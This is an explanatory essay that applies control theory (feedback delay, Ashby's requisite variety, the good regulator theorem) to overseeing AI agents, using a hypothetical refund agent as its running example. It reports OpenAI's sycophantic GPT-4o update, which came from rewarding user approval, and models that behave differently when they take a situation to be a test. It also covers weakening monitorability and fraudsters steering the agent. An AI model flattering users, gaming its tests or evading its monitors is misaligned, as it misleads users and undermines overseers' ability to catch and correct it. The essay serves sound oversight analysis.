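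If the state is just text, anyone who can see all the text knows the state exactly. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for models whose only memory is a sliding window of text. Once the model has written enough to fill the window, an observer who has read the output knows everything in it. The result fails if the model also works from a system prompt (standing instructions) hidden from the observer, because several different internal histories could then produce the same visible words. A retailer that writes its agent's system prompt is better able than its customers to know the state, unless the company supplying the model has added instructions of its own.

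So a state can be unidentified even when it is visible. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^4,699 possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. The retailer can read the agent's current sequence, but it can't sort all the possible sequences beforehand into those that lead to a wrong payment and those that don't.

Researchers have responded by asking which states a controller can reach, without listing the states in between. One definition in the survey by Nosrati and colleagues applies to a collection of starting texts, each paired with a desired output. A model is k–ε controllable on that collection if prompts of at most k tokens can produce the desired output in at least a fraction 1 − ε of cases. For a single attention layer, the component that weighs tokens against one another, researchers have proved that some outputs are unreachable when the influence of the existing text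 exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises in proportion to k, so a longer prompt can overcome a stronger influence.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate what is reachable by sampling. They treat a conversation as a control process in which the user's prompts are the actions, and they measure some property of the reply, such as its length. A model is controllable over a range of values if a user can reach all of them from every starting prompt. Their method needs no knowledge of the model's insides. To be confident of having seen every kind of result that has at least probability p, a tester needs at least

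m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, where N is the number of kinds of result and δ is the accepted chance of missing one. (The tester also needs at least N samples.)

Suppose the retailer sorts the agent's decisions into three kinds: pay, decline and pass to an employee. It wants to know which of these a certain type of false claim can produce, and accepts a 5% chance of missing one. It needs 408 test claims to catch every decision with a probability of at least 1 in 100, and about 41,000 to catch every decision with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Automation makes that many tests practical, but the guarantee covers only claims drawn in the same way as the test claims, whereas a fraudster keeps changing his story until one works.

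When Cheng and colleagues applied the method to language models and image generators, they found that the models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and that the results varied greatly with the model and the task. This is good evidence against assuming that the right prompt can always produce the desired output. It is weaker evidence about whether a company can keep an agent safe, because their definition of control requires every possible reply to be reachable from every starting point. A retailer needs to be able to reach "On hold" from anywhere, and would prefer that "pay a claim with no order behind it" be unreachable.

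Another approach changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to each token. Most such methods push these numbers in a direction that has worked before, and Nosrati and colleagues conclude that control with hard limits and guarantees is still largely unrealised. They describe one exception, linear semantic control. Its designers first train a simple detector at each layer to score the activations for some attribute, and set a range of acceptable scores. As the model writes, the method checks the score at each layer and, if it is out of range, makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. The mathematical guarantee covers only the score, so if the detector learned from unrepresentative examples, the text can be unacceptable even when the score is in range.

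Guarantees matter more when errors are permanent. A thermostat can correct an error a minute later, but a wrong payment stays in the "Paid" column. Even if the retailer reduces the chance of a wrong payment to 1 in 1,000 per refund, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 refunds is about 63%.

The state-space description of a language model also leaves unclear who is controlling it. The equation adds each token to the sequence in the same way regardless of who supplied it, so the retailer's instructions and the customer's message both become part of the state. A fraudster's message is a disturbance to the retailer but a control action to the fraudster, and a model that responds more readily to prompts may also respond more readily to the fraudster's. The standard reserves the word "controller" for someone authorised, but the model receives only text, and authorisation is a property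 of the person who wrote it.

For these reasons, the most dependable control over the refund agent uses a much shorter list of states than the model has. The payment system can refuse to refund an order twice or for more than its price, and it can hold every refund for ten minutes, during which only logged-in staff can press the hold button. These rules hold in all 10^4,699 states, including those nobody has identified, because the payment system enforces them without reading the conversation. They limit how much the shop can lose on refunds. If 1,000 customers each bought a $40 lamp, the agent can't refund more than $40,000 on those orders. But the rules don't prevent harm that never passes through the payment system, such as the agent refusing 700 valid claims.

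## Feedback and the limits that delay and poor measurement set

Payment rules can't make the refund agent pay the right people, so the retailer has to look at the results and correct the agent. This can go wrong if the figures arrive too late or don't show what the retailer needs to know.

### Error, gain and delay

Suppose the retailer sells lamps at $40 and receives 1,000 refund claims a week, about half of them valid. An agent that paid every valid claim and no others would pay an average of $20 per claim, so the retailer makes $20 the target. For several weeks the average has been $24, so the agent is paying 600 claims a week instead of 500.

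The error is the difference between the measured result and the target, here $4. Each week the head of customer service changes the agent's instructions to remove a fraction k of the error, called the gain. With k = 0.8, an error of $4 leads to a cut of $3.20.

Feedback is negative when it works against the error and positive when it adds to it. If nobody corrected the agent and word spread that the shop pays easily, new false claims might raise the error by half every week, from $4 to $6, then $9, then $13.50. That would be positive feedback, which also causes the squeal of a public-address system.

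The manager's corrections are negative feedback, but the figures may be old. Write x(t) for the error in week t and d for the age of the figures in weeks. Then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

The table shows the average refund when k = 0.8, assuming that each change to the instructions has exactly the intended effect.

| Week | Fresh figures (d = 0) | One week old (d = 1) | Two weeks old (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
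| 0 | $24.00 | $24.00 | $24.00 |
| 1 | $20.80 | $20.80 | $20.80 |
| 2 | $20.16 | $17.60 | $17.60 |
| 3 | $20.03 | $16.96 | $14.40 |
| 4 | $20.01 | $18.88 | $13.76 |
| 6 | $20.00 | $22.21 | $20.16 |
| 8 | $20.00 | $19.39 | $28.61 |
| 13 | $20.00 | $20.87 | $7.20 |
| 18 | $20.00 | $20.37 | $38.19 |

If the figures are fresh, the average settles within a few weeks. It reaches $20 because each correction adds to the earlier ones, as in Maxwell's true governors, whereas the cruise control in the earlier example always fell slightly short. If the figures are one week old, the average overshoots several times before settling. If they are two weeks old, its swings keep growing.

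The trouble in the last column starts at the end of week 2, when the average is already $2.40 too low but the manager's newest figure is still $24, so the manager cuts another $3.20. For part of every swing, the correction arrives after the error has changed sign, so feedback that should be negative acts as positive feedback. By week 22 the formula gives an average of −$4.45, which is impossible. A real shop would alternate between refusing everyone and, about a month later, paying nearly everyone.

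### How strong a correction can be

The largest safe gain depends on the delay. To find it, look for solutions in which the same number λ multiplies the error every week. Substituting x(t) = λ^t into the formula gives

λ^(d+1) = λ^d − k.

The error shrinks to zero if every λ that solves this equation has a magnitude below 1. If a λ is complex, the error swings back and forth as it grows or shrinks. Maxwell's condition on the roots of his equation is the equivalent test for motion that changes continuously.

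- With fresh figures, λ = 1 − k, so the loop settles for any k between 0 and 2. Above 1 it overshoots but still settles. A gain of 1.5, for example, gives errors of $4, −$2, $1 and −$0.50.
- With figures one week old, λ² − λ + k = 0. When k is above 1/4, the two solutions are a complex pair whose product is k. Each has size √k, so k must be below 1.
- With figures two weeks old, λ³ − λ² + k = 0, and k must be below about 0.618.

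The last limit comes from looking at the borderline, where swings neither grow nor shrink. There λ has size exactly 1 and equals cos θ + i sin θ for some angle θ. Rewriting the equation as λ^d(λ − 1) = −k and comparing the sizes of the two sides gives k = 2 sin(θ/2). Comparing their angles gives θ = π/(2d + 1). So for any delay

largest k = 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)),

and at that gain the swing repeats every 4d + 2 weeks. A ten-week delay leaves room only for gains below about 0.15.

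The manager in the table could therefore fix the problem by correcting less. With k = 0.3 and figures two weeks old, the average dips to $18.96 in week 6 and stays within 30 cents of $20 from week 10 on. But a low gain leaves a large error when the disturbance is steady. If fraudsters push the average up by $1 every week, the error settles where the weekly correction equals the weekly push, at 1/k dollars, or $3.33 when k = 0.3. With figures two weeks old, no stable gain can keep this error below about $1.62, whereas fresh figures would allow a gain of 1 and an error of $1.

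A good manager would also do better than the formula by remembering recent decisions. A manager who cut $3.20 last week can subtract that from the old figure to estimate the current error. This works as long as the cuts have the expected effect and nothing else moves the average. A new fraud would make the estimate wrong, and the manager would not see the fraud in the figures for another two weeks.

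### Knowing when to stop a machine

In the refund example a person makes the corrections once a week. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, asked what happens when the machine works much faster than the person correcting it. He was attacking the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. His argument has four steps:

1. Human action is feedback. People avert a disaster by noticing where a machine is heading and changing its course.
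2. Feedback takes information as well as power. The ability to change the machine's course is useless to people who have no grounds for using it.
3. A machine may work through its data faster than people can follow, so that they understand what it did only long after it has finished.
4. People may therefore have a working off switch and not know, until too late, when to use it.

The third step does not require a machine more intelligent than its makers. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand every element of a machine's behaviour, but he argued that they might understand it too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine must develop at the same pace as its performance.

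His evidence for the third step is uneven. He cited checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. This shows that the programmer couldn't foresee the moves, but anyone could have switched off the computer between games. The bottle factory is a better example. Its owner programs it for maximum output, and unsalable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is dangerous even without split-second operations, because the damage builds up faster than the owner learns of it.

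Wiener illustrated the second step with two medical conditions. A paralysed patient can't move his muscles. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but he gets no reliable signals about what position he is in or whether he is about to fall, and so he can't stand up. Wiener thought ataxia could be "quite as much of a deprivation as paralysis". In the terms of a control loop, paralysis is a failure of the actuator and ataxia is a failure of the sensor. (The patients with purpose tremor look more like the loop in the table's last column, because their hands respond but the corrections overshoot.)

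A retailer that worries only about the off switch for its AI agent is guarding against being unable to stop the agent, but not against noticing a problem too late. Suppose a fraudster finds a story that the agent accepts, and the agent starts paying ten false claims of $40 every minute. The supervisor notices after three hours and then needs ten seconds to stop all payments, by which time the shop has lost about $72,000. A switch that worked in one second would have saved $60, while noticing in half the time would have saved $36,000.

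People can slow a machine down, as the ten-minute wait before each payment does, but the wait doesn't help against a false claim that looks genuine until the courier's report arrives on Friday. They can also have another machine monitor it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers now typically have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Such a monitor can keep pace with the agent, but AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. Wiener's second step also applies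 to the monitor, which can stop a harmful action only if the text and actions it reads reveal the harm.

### How OpenAI's measurements missed flattery

Fast feedback doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing, as the lamp retailer's average does. The average is exactly $20 if the agent pays all 500 valid claims and refuses all 500 false ones, but it is also $20 if the agent does the reverse. The average therefore doesn't show whether the agent decided every claim correctly or every claim wrongly, which is a failure of observability.

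OpenAI had a failure of measurement in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got past the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals and their relative weights therefore serve as both target and sensor. In this update OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal,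 which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the new signal probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

The refund agent would go wrong in the same way if the retailer trained it on customers' ratings. People with false claims are as pleased to receive $40 as people with valid ones, so an agent that learned to maximise its ratings would pay all 1,000 claims.

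OpenAI checked the model in several ways before releasing it:

- Its standard tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests that governed releases measured sycophancy.
- It ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

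The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test relied heavily on users' approval, as did the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please people was bound to do well on it. The test therefore didn't provide the independent confirmation it had seemed to.

Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it could act on it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and could not undo advice that people had already taken. In Wiener's terms this was closer to ataxia than to paralysis. The comparison is imperfect because the testers had supplied a signal and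 OpenAI gave it too little weight.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Better tests of single replies won't fully fix this, because a reply that someone likes today may do harm that shows up only months later. If a company waits for that evidence, the long delay makes strong corrections risky.

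### People as supervisors

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, which may be a reason to have people watch AI agents at work. But recent experiments suggest that people are good at catching some errors and bad at others.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. In one of them, employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at the same time. An interface showed them the agent's plan, a description of every action and regular screenshots. They could change the plan or take over the browser, and the agent needed their approval for irreversible actions. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got these results:

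| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The researchers picked tasks that sometimes made the agent fail, so these figures are weak evidence of how often supervised agents go wrong, and the individual mistakes are more useful. The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, though only two were in the cart. The participant was relying on a description written by the system he or she was supposed to check.

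To improve the display, the team redesigned it to show what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with the new version, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, but a display that makes supervisors more confident in wrong judgments could do real damage, because it gives them less reason to check again.

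People are more likely to notice a failure when feedback makes it visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant encountered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and code with a defect that made the checks fail. The researchers recorded gaze, heart signals, clicks and what participants said about their own attention. Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread visible evidence of the defect.

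In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, the same team found that people checked an AI's work less when it had been doing well. One said that once the agent was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In a control loop, this amounts to a gain that falls when the error has been small for a while. An error that goes unnoticed does not raise the gain again.

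Checking less is often sensible, since checking everything would cost more than the agent saves, but it makes rare errors very hard to catch. Suppose the refund agent settles 10,000 claims and gets 50 of them wrong. A supervisor who checks 500 claims at random can expect to see two or three of the wrong ones. If the supervisor recognises half of those, about 49 of the 50 errors go through.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing an agent's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that people should supervise the agent while it works. This would shorten the delay, but the browser study shows that it isn't enough, because participants in that study were already free to intervene while the agent was working. The evidence also has a general weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial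 checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in their real jobs. An employee who has to answer for a bad refund might check more carefully than a volunteer, but might also check less carefully by the four-hundredth claim of the day.

### Tests that change the result

In the general equation for measurement, y = h(x), the reading y depends only on the system's state x. This works for a thermometer, which doesn't change how a room behaves. But an AI model may behave differently when it classifies its situation as a test. The reading then also depends on that classification, m, and one could write y = h(x, m). This complicates the work of a body like AISI, which gets much of its evidence from testing models before release.

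Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured the effect at OpenAI by comparing safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about what the test was for.

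In an experiment that helped explain this, telling the agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. So a model's guess about the purpose of a test seems to matter more than whether it notices the test. In these cases the tests made the models look less safe than they were, which is less dangerous than the opposite error, but tests of the next model may not err in the same direction.

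More testing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the refund agent pays 1% of false claims when it takes them for tests and 5% otherwise. The retailer will see about 4 wrong payments in 400 test claims and about 400 in 40,000. The extra tests make its estimate of the 1% rate more precise but don't reveal the 5% rate. The sampling guarantees in the previous section have the same weakness, because they assume that test claims and real ones produce results in the same way.

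The gap may depend on how realistic the test is, and it may change with every new version of the model. The retailer therefore cannot assume that a fixed correction will work, as it would for a thermometer that always reads two degrees low. Hsu and Arnesen propose to keep measuring the gap by comparing test results with decisions in real use. A retailer can do this only if its staff review a sample of real refunds and establish which customers deserved the money. That takes time, so a more trustworthy measurement may well arrive later.

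### Acting on a forecast

A controller that can't wait for results can use feedforward and act on a forecast. Suppose the retailer expects fraudsters to push the average refund up by an amount ŵ every week and tightens the agent's instructions by that amount in advance. If the true push is w, then

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d) + w − ŵ,

and, as long as k is within the stable range, the error settles at (w − ŵ)/k. With k = 0.3 and a true push of $1 a week, the error is $3.33 if the retailer forecasts nothing and 67 cents if it forecasts 80 cents of the push. The forecast does not use the old figures, so it makes the average no more likely to swing. But if the retailer forecasts a $1 push and no fraudsters come, the average settles $3.33 below the target, and some honest customers go without refunds.

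Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a forecast in this way in November 2026 to decide whether it had reached a threshold in its safety policy, which it calls a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation of the research plausibly explains the change.

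The words "or expects" allow for feedforward. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic came to rely on them in the documents it filed for its stock-market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on the behaviour of its existing models. One day earlier it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research.

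There was good reason not to wait for clear results, because a benchmark score arrives after the research that produced the model. At twice the normal pace, a six-month wait would allow as much progress as a normal year. Even experts with access to the data found it hard to say when the threshold had been crossed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal records. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI accounted for much of the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that figures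 in the private version of that risk report imply an acceleration of 1.97 times, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed in July. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded in early November that it had been crossed.

Feedforward requires acting on a forecast as well as making one, so declaring the threshold met is only half of it. Anthropic's policy contains plans for this stage, including recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. In the November filing, however, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

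Outsiders also have little means of judging the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Zinner adds that the redacted material included forecasts for future models, and that the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Unless the company publishes those details, outsiders cannot later compare the forecast with what happened.

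## What a controller must be able to do and to know

A controller with prompt, accurate data can still fail because it has too few ways to respond. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby worked out how many it needs. His law concerns variety, the number of distinguishable states or responses, and applies equally to a thermostat, a person and an AI monitor.

### Ashby's game

Ashby introduced the law of requisite variety through a game. One player, D, represents the disturbances and picks a row of a table. The other player, R, represents the controller and picks a column after seeing D's row. The outcome is the entry where the row and column cross. The law sets a lower limit on the number of different outcomes to which R can restrict the game when D may pick any row.

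Suppose the refund agent has decided three claims, and each decision is as likely to be wrong as right. This gives eight equally likely patterns of error. A reviewer can leave or reverse only the first decision. Each entry below lists the decisions that are wrong after the review.

| Decisions the agent got wrong | Reviewer leaves decision 1 | Reviewer reverses decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 |
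| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

The sensible strategy is to reverse decision 1 whenever it is wrong. That leaves four possible outcomes: no errors, an error in decision 2, an error in decision 3, or errors in both.

No strategy can leave fewer than four. In this table no outcome appears twice in the same column, so each outcome can serve for at most one row per column, or two rows in all. Eight rows therefore need at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. Counting in bits (logarithms to base 2) turns the division into a subtraction. If V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

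V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

If a controller has two possible responses (1 bit of variety) to eight possible disturbances (3 bits), at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain. Ashby summed this up as "variety can destroy variety".

The law gives a minimum, but the controller may not be able to reach it with a particular table. If the second column contained eight outcomes that appeared nowhere in the first, every strategy would leave eight possible outcomes.

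The minimum also depends on the rule that no outcome may repeat within a column. Ashby relaxed this rule to let an outcome appear up to k times in a column, and the limit became V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R. For example, pressing the hold button before any money leaves puts every claim on hold, whatever the agent decided, so all eight rows of that column have the same outcome. Log k is then 3 bits, and one response is enough to reduce eight disturbances to one outcome.

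Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how entries can fit into a table, so no invention will overturn it. For the same reason, we can't learn anything about a real system from the law until somebody has checked that system's table. The law also limits only the number of outcomes, regardless of whether they are good or bad. A reviewer who made sure that decision 1 was always wrong would also leave four outcomes.

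### Ways round the limit

In a busy week the agent settles 10,000 claims, and a few reviewers have time to check 500. If each decision had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, the errors would have a variety of 10,000 bits. By choosing whether to leave or reverse each of the 500 decisions they check, the reviewers could remove at most 500 bits, leaving at least 9,500.

The retailer can reduce the disturbances. The most obvious way is to use a better agent, because an agent that is nearly always right makes most patterns of error very unlikely. Entropy takes this into account. It is the average uncertainty in bits,

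H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility, and it equals the variety in bits when all possibilities are equally likely. If the agent gets 0.5% of its decisions wrong, independently of one another, the entropy of 10,000 decisions is only about 454 bits. The payment system's refusal to refund an order twice removes another kind of error before anyone has to respond to it. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls a constant reduction of this sort buffering.

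The retailer can also add responses by hiring reviewers or having another AI system check the agent. Ashby wrote that, according to his law, Hitler's power as a controller "amounted to just 1 man-power", although people commonly described his control over Germany as total. A dictator rules through officials, who supply the missing variety by making their own decisions, and he then has to control the officials. An AI monitor raises the same problem, because its mistakes are new disturbances. The management theorist Stafford Beer later applied Ashby's law to companies.

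A response that affects many claims at once is powerful, but it adds little variety. Suppose a reviewer holds all 300 refunds to accounts opened this week. This single choice treats every customer alike, so if ten of them are fraudsters, the reviewer stops ten wrong payments but also makes 290 honest people wait.

The third possibility is to accept a wider set of outcomes. If the retailer in the three-claims example tolerates one wrong decision in three, four outcomes are acceptable: no errors, or a single error in decision 1, 2 or 3. A supervisor with two responses, leaving all three decisions or reversing all three, can then handle all eight disturbances by reversing whenever at least two decisions are wrong. But if only decisions 1 and 2 were wrong, the reversal makes decision 3 wrong. Someone with the authority to do so must decide whether it is fair for the third customer to lose a correct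 decision so that the other two can have one.

### Variety that goes unused

The errors in a week's decisions carry about 454 bits, and the reviewers can supply 500, so the law doesn't rule out correcting all 50 or so mistakes. In practice the reviewers will correct far fewer, because random checks miss most mistakes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts requisite variety among four things anyone needs to be in control. Requisite variety includes how much power a system has to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use that power. The paper distinguishes the variety a system has, which one can call its intrinsic variety, from the variety it will actually use, its effective variety. A supervisor who would never press their off switch has two responses available but always gives the same one, so their effective variety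 is zero bits.

Ashby's own mathematics supports the distinction. He proved a second version of the law using entropies. Write H(E) for the entropy of the outcomes, and H(D|R) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. The column rule becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), and the proof is one chain:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

When the controller always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero, which leaves

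H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

H(R) is the entropy of the responses the controller makes, so responses it never gives add nothing to it. If reviewers check 500 random claims and reverse the two or three wrong decisions they can expect to find, their responses have an entropy of about 23 bits, which leaves at least 431 of the 454 bits.

People lose effective variety in the same way when they stop checking carefully because the agent has been doing well, even though their permissions haven't changed. Chin and colleagues add that a controller may lack variety in time or space, because it reacts too slowly or can't reach the place where it needs to act.

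### How much observation can add

In Ashby's game the controller is told the row, but a real controller has to obtain that information, and Ashby concluded that its capacity as a controller can't exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, so together they bring him 576,000 bits a day. That is less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation, and he can't make up the difference by giving more orders.

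This also explains why animals have sensitive skins and a good deal of curiosity. Both expose an animal to more disturbance, but they also give it information that helps it choose better responses. Similarly, a refund agent that accepts photographs is exposed to forged ones, but without photographs it would have much less information for judging claims.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put an exact upper limit on the value of observing a system:

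ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is how much a controller can reduce the system's entropy using feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it could reduce it without observing the system. I(X;C), the mutual information between system and controller, is how much the controller's observation reduces uncertainty about the system's state. ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most I(X;C), so each bit the controller observes lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

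Their simplest example has a system in state 0 or 1 and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. A single refund decision works the same way. If the decision is as likely to be wrong as right, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. A reviewer who knows nothing about the case can leave the decision or reverse it, but the odds stay the same, so ΔH_open is zero. A perfectly reliable courier's report supplies 1 bit and lets the reviewer remove all the uncertainty. A report that is right nine times in ten supplies about 0.53 bits. A reviewer who follows it is still wrong one time in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

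Sometimes a controller needs no information. The hold button puts every unpaid claim on hold without anybody reading them, so it removes all uncertainty about where the claims will end up. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than low entropy, and the hold button illustrates this because it also keeps honest customers from getting their money.

In a chaotic system, by contrast, uncertainty may grow whatever the controller does. If it doubles at every step, the controller has to observe at least 1 bit per step merely to stop it growing. Touchette and Lloyd compare a feedback controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that uses what it knows about the particles of a gas to reduce the gas's entropy. (This is the Maxwell who analysed governors.)

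Their inequality covers a single action. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the inequality. The theorem is therefore of little use to a retailer judging a year of reviews.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, appeared to prove that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. They concluded that a brain, insofar as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and some people still take its title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), an essay on machine consciousness, sensibly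 denies that a controller with a model must be conscious, but fully accepts that every good controller needs a model.

The theorem itself is much more modest. A system is in some state s, and the probability of each state is known and fixed. The controller gives a response r, possibly choosing at random, and s and r together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby call the controller optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. They then argue as follows:

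1. Suppose an optimal controller sometimes answers the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes.
2. It could use one of these responses more often and the other less, so that the more common outcome became more common still. Making the probabilities more unequal lowers the entropy.
3. The controller was therefore not optimal after all. So every response that an optimal controller uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
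4. The controller can drop all but one of those responses without changing any outcome. Its response is then a function of the state, r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal controller always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. They call such a controller a model of the system. They admit that some optimal controllers are not models even in this sense, but say that these are unnecessarily complex. One example would be an agent that chooses at random between email and letter when it declines a false claim, if both had the same result.

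Conant and Ashby's proof does not require the controller to represent anything. An agent that put every claim on hold for ever would always produce the same outcome, so the entropy of its outcomes would be zero. Its response would be a constant function of the state. By their definitions, it would be both an optimal controller and a model of its customers, even though it never read their messages.

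A reader made the same objection in the comments on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, using the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A controller can do nothing and let the streets fill every time, which minimises entropy and so counts as good regulation. Another reader replied that "regulator" here means something that keeps results regular, and that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success as low entropy. The reply is correct, since they began with a set of good events, such as a hunter's shot hitting a pheasant, and then said they would use entropy instead. But a dead animal can also be very regular, so the change of definition removes the support for their claim about the brain.

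The mathematician John Baez reported that he got stuck reading the paper, partly because it never clearly states its hypotheses, and he worked out his own version of what the theorem ought to say.

### Attempts to repair it

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. He objected that in the proof the controller sees the system's state perfectly, so a controller that merely copies that state counts as a model of the system.

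His first repair gives the controller evidence about the state instead, and asks it to achieve the best result on average. The simplest optimal controller then responds only to the probability of each state given the evidence, so it behaves as if it had calculated those probabilities. This still doesn't show that it calculates them, since a large enough table of stored responses would behave identically.

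His second repair does require a model. Suppose the agent reads customers' messages on Monday, can keep only a short note on each, and must decide on Friday, when more information arrives. On Monday's evidence, one claim is 70% likely to be genuine and another 90%. If Friday's decision depends only on whether a claim is more likely genuine than not, the agent can write "pay" for both. But if the level of confidence required on Friday may be anything, depending on the price of the item, the notes must distinguish 70% from 90%.

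Wentworth proves that the note must contain exactly the probabilities, in some code or other, under four conditions:

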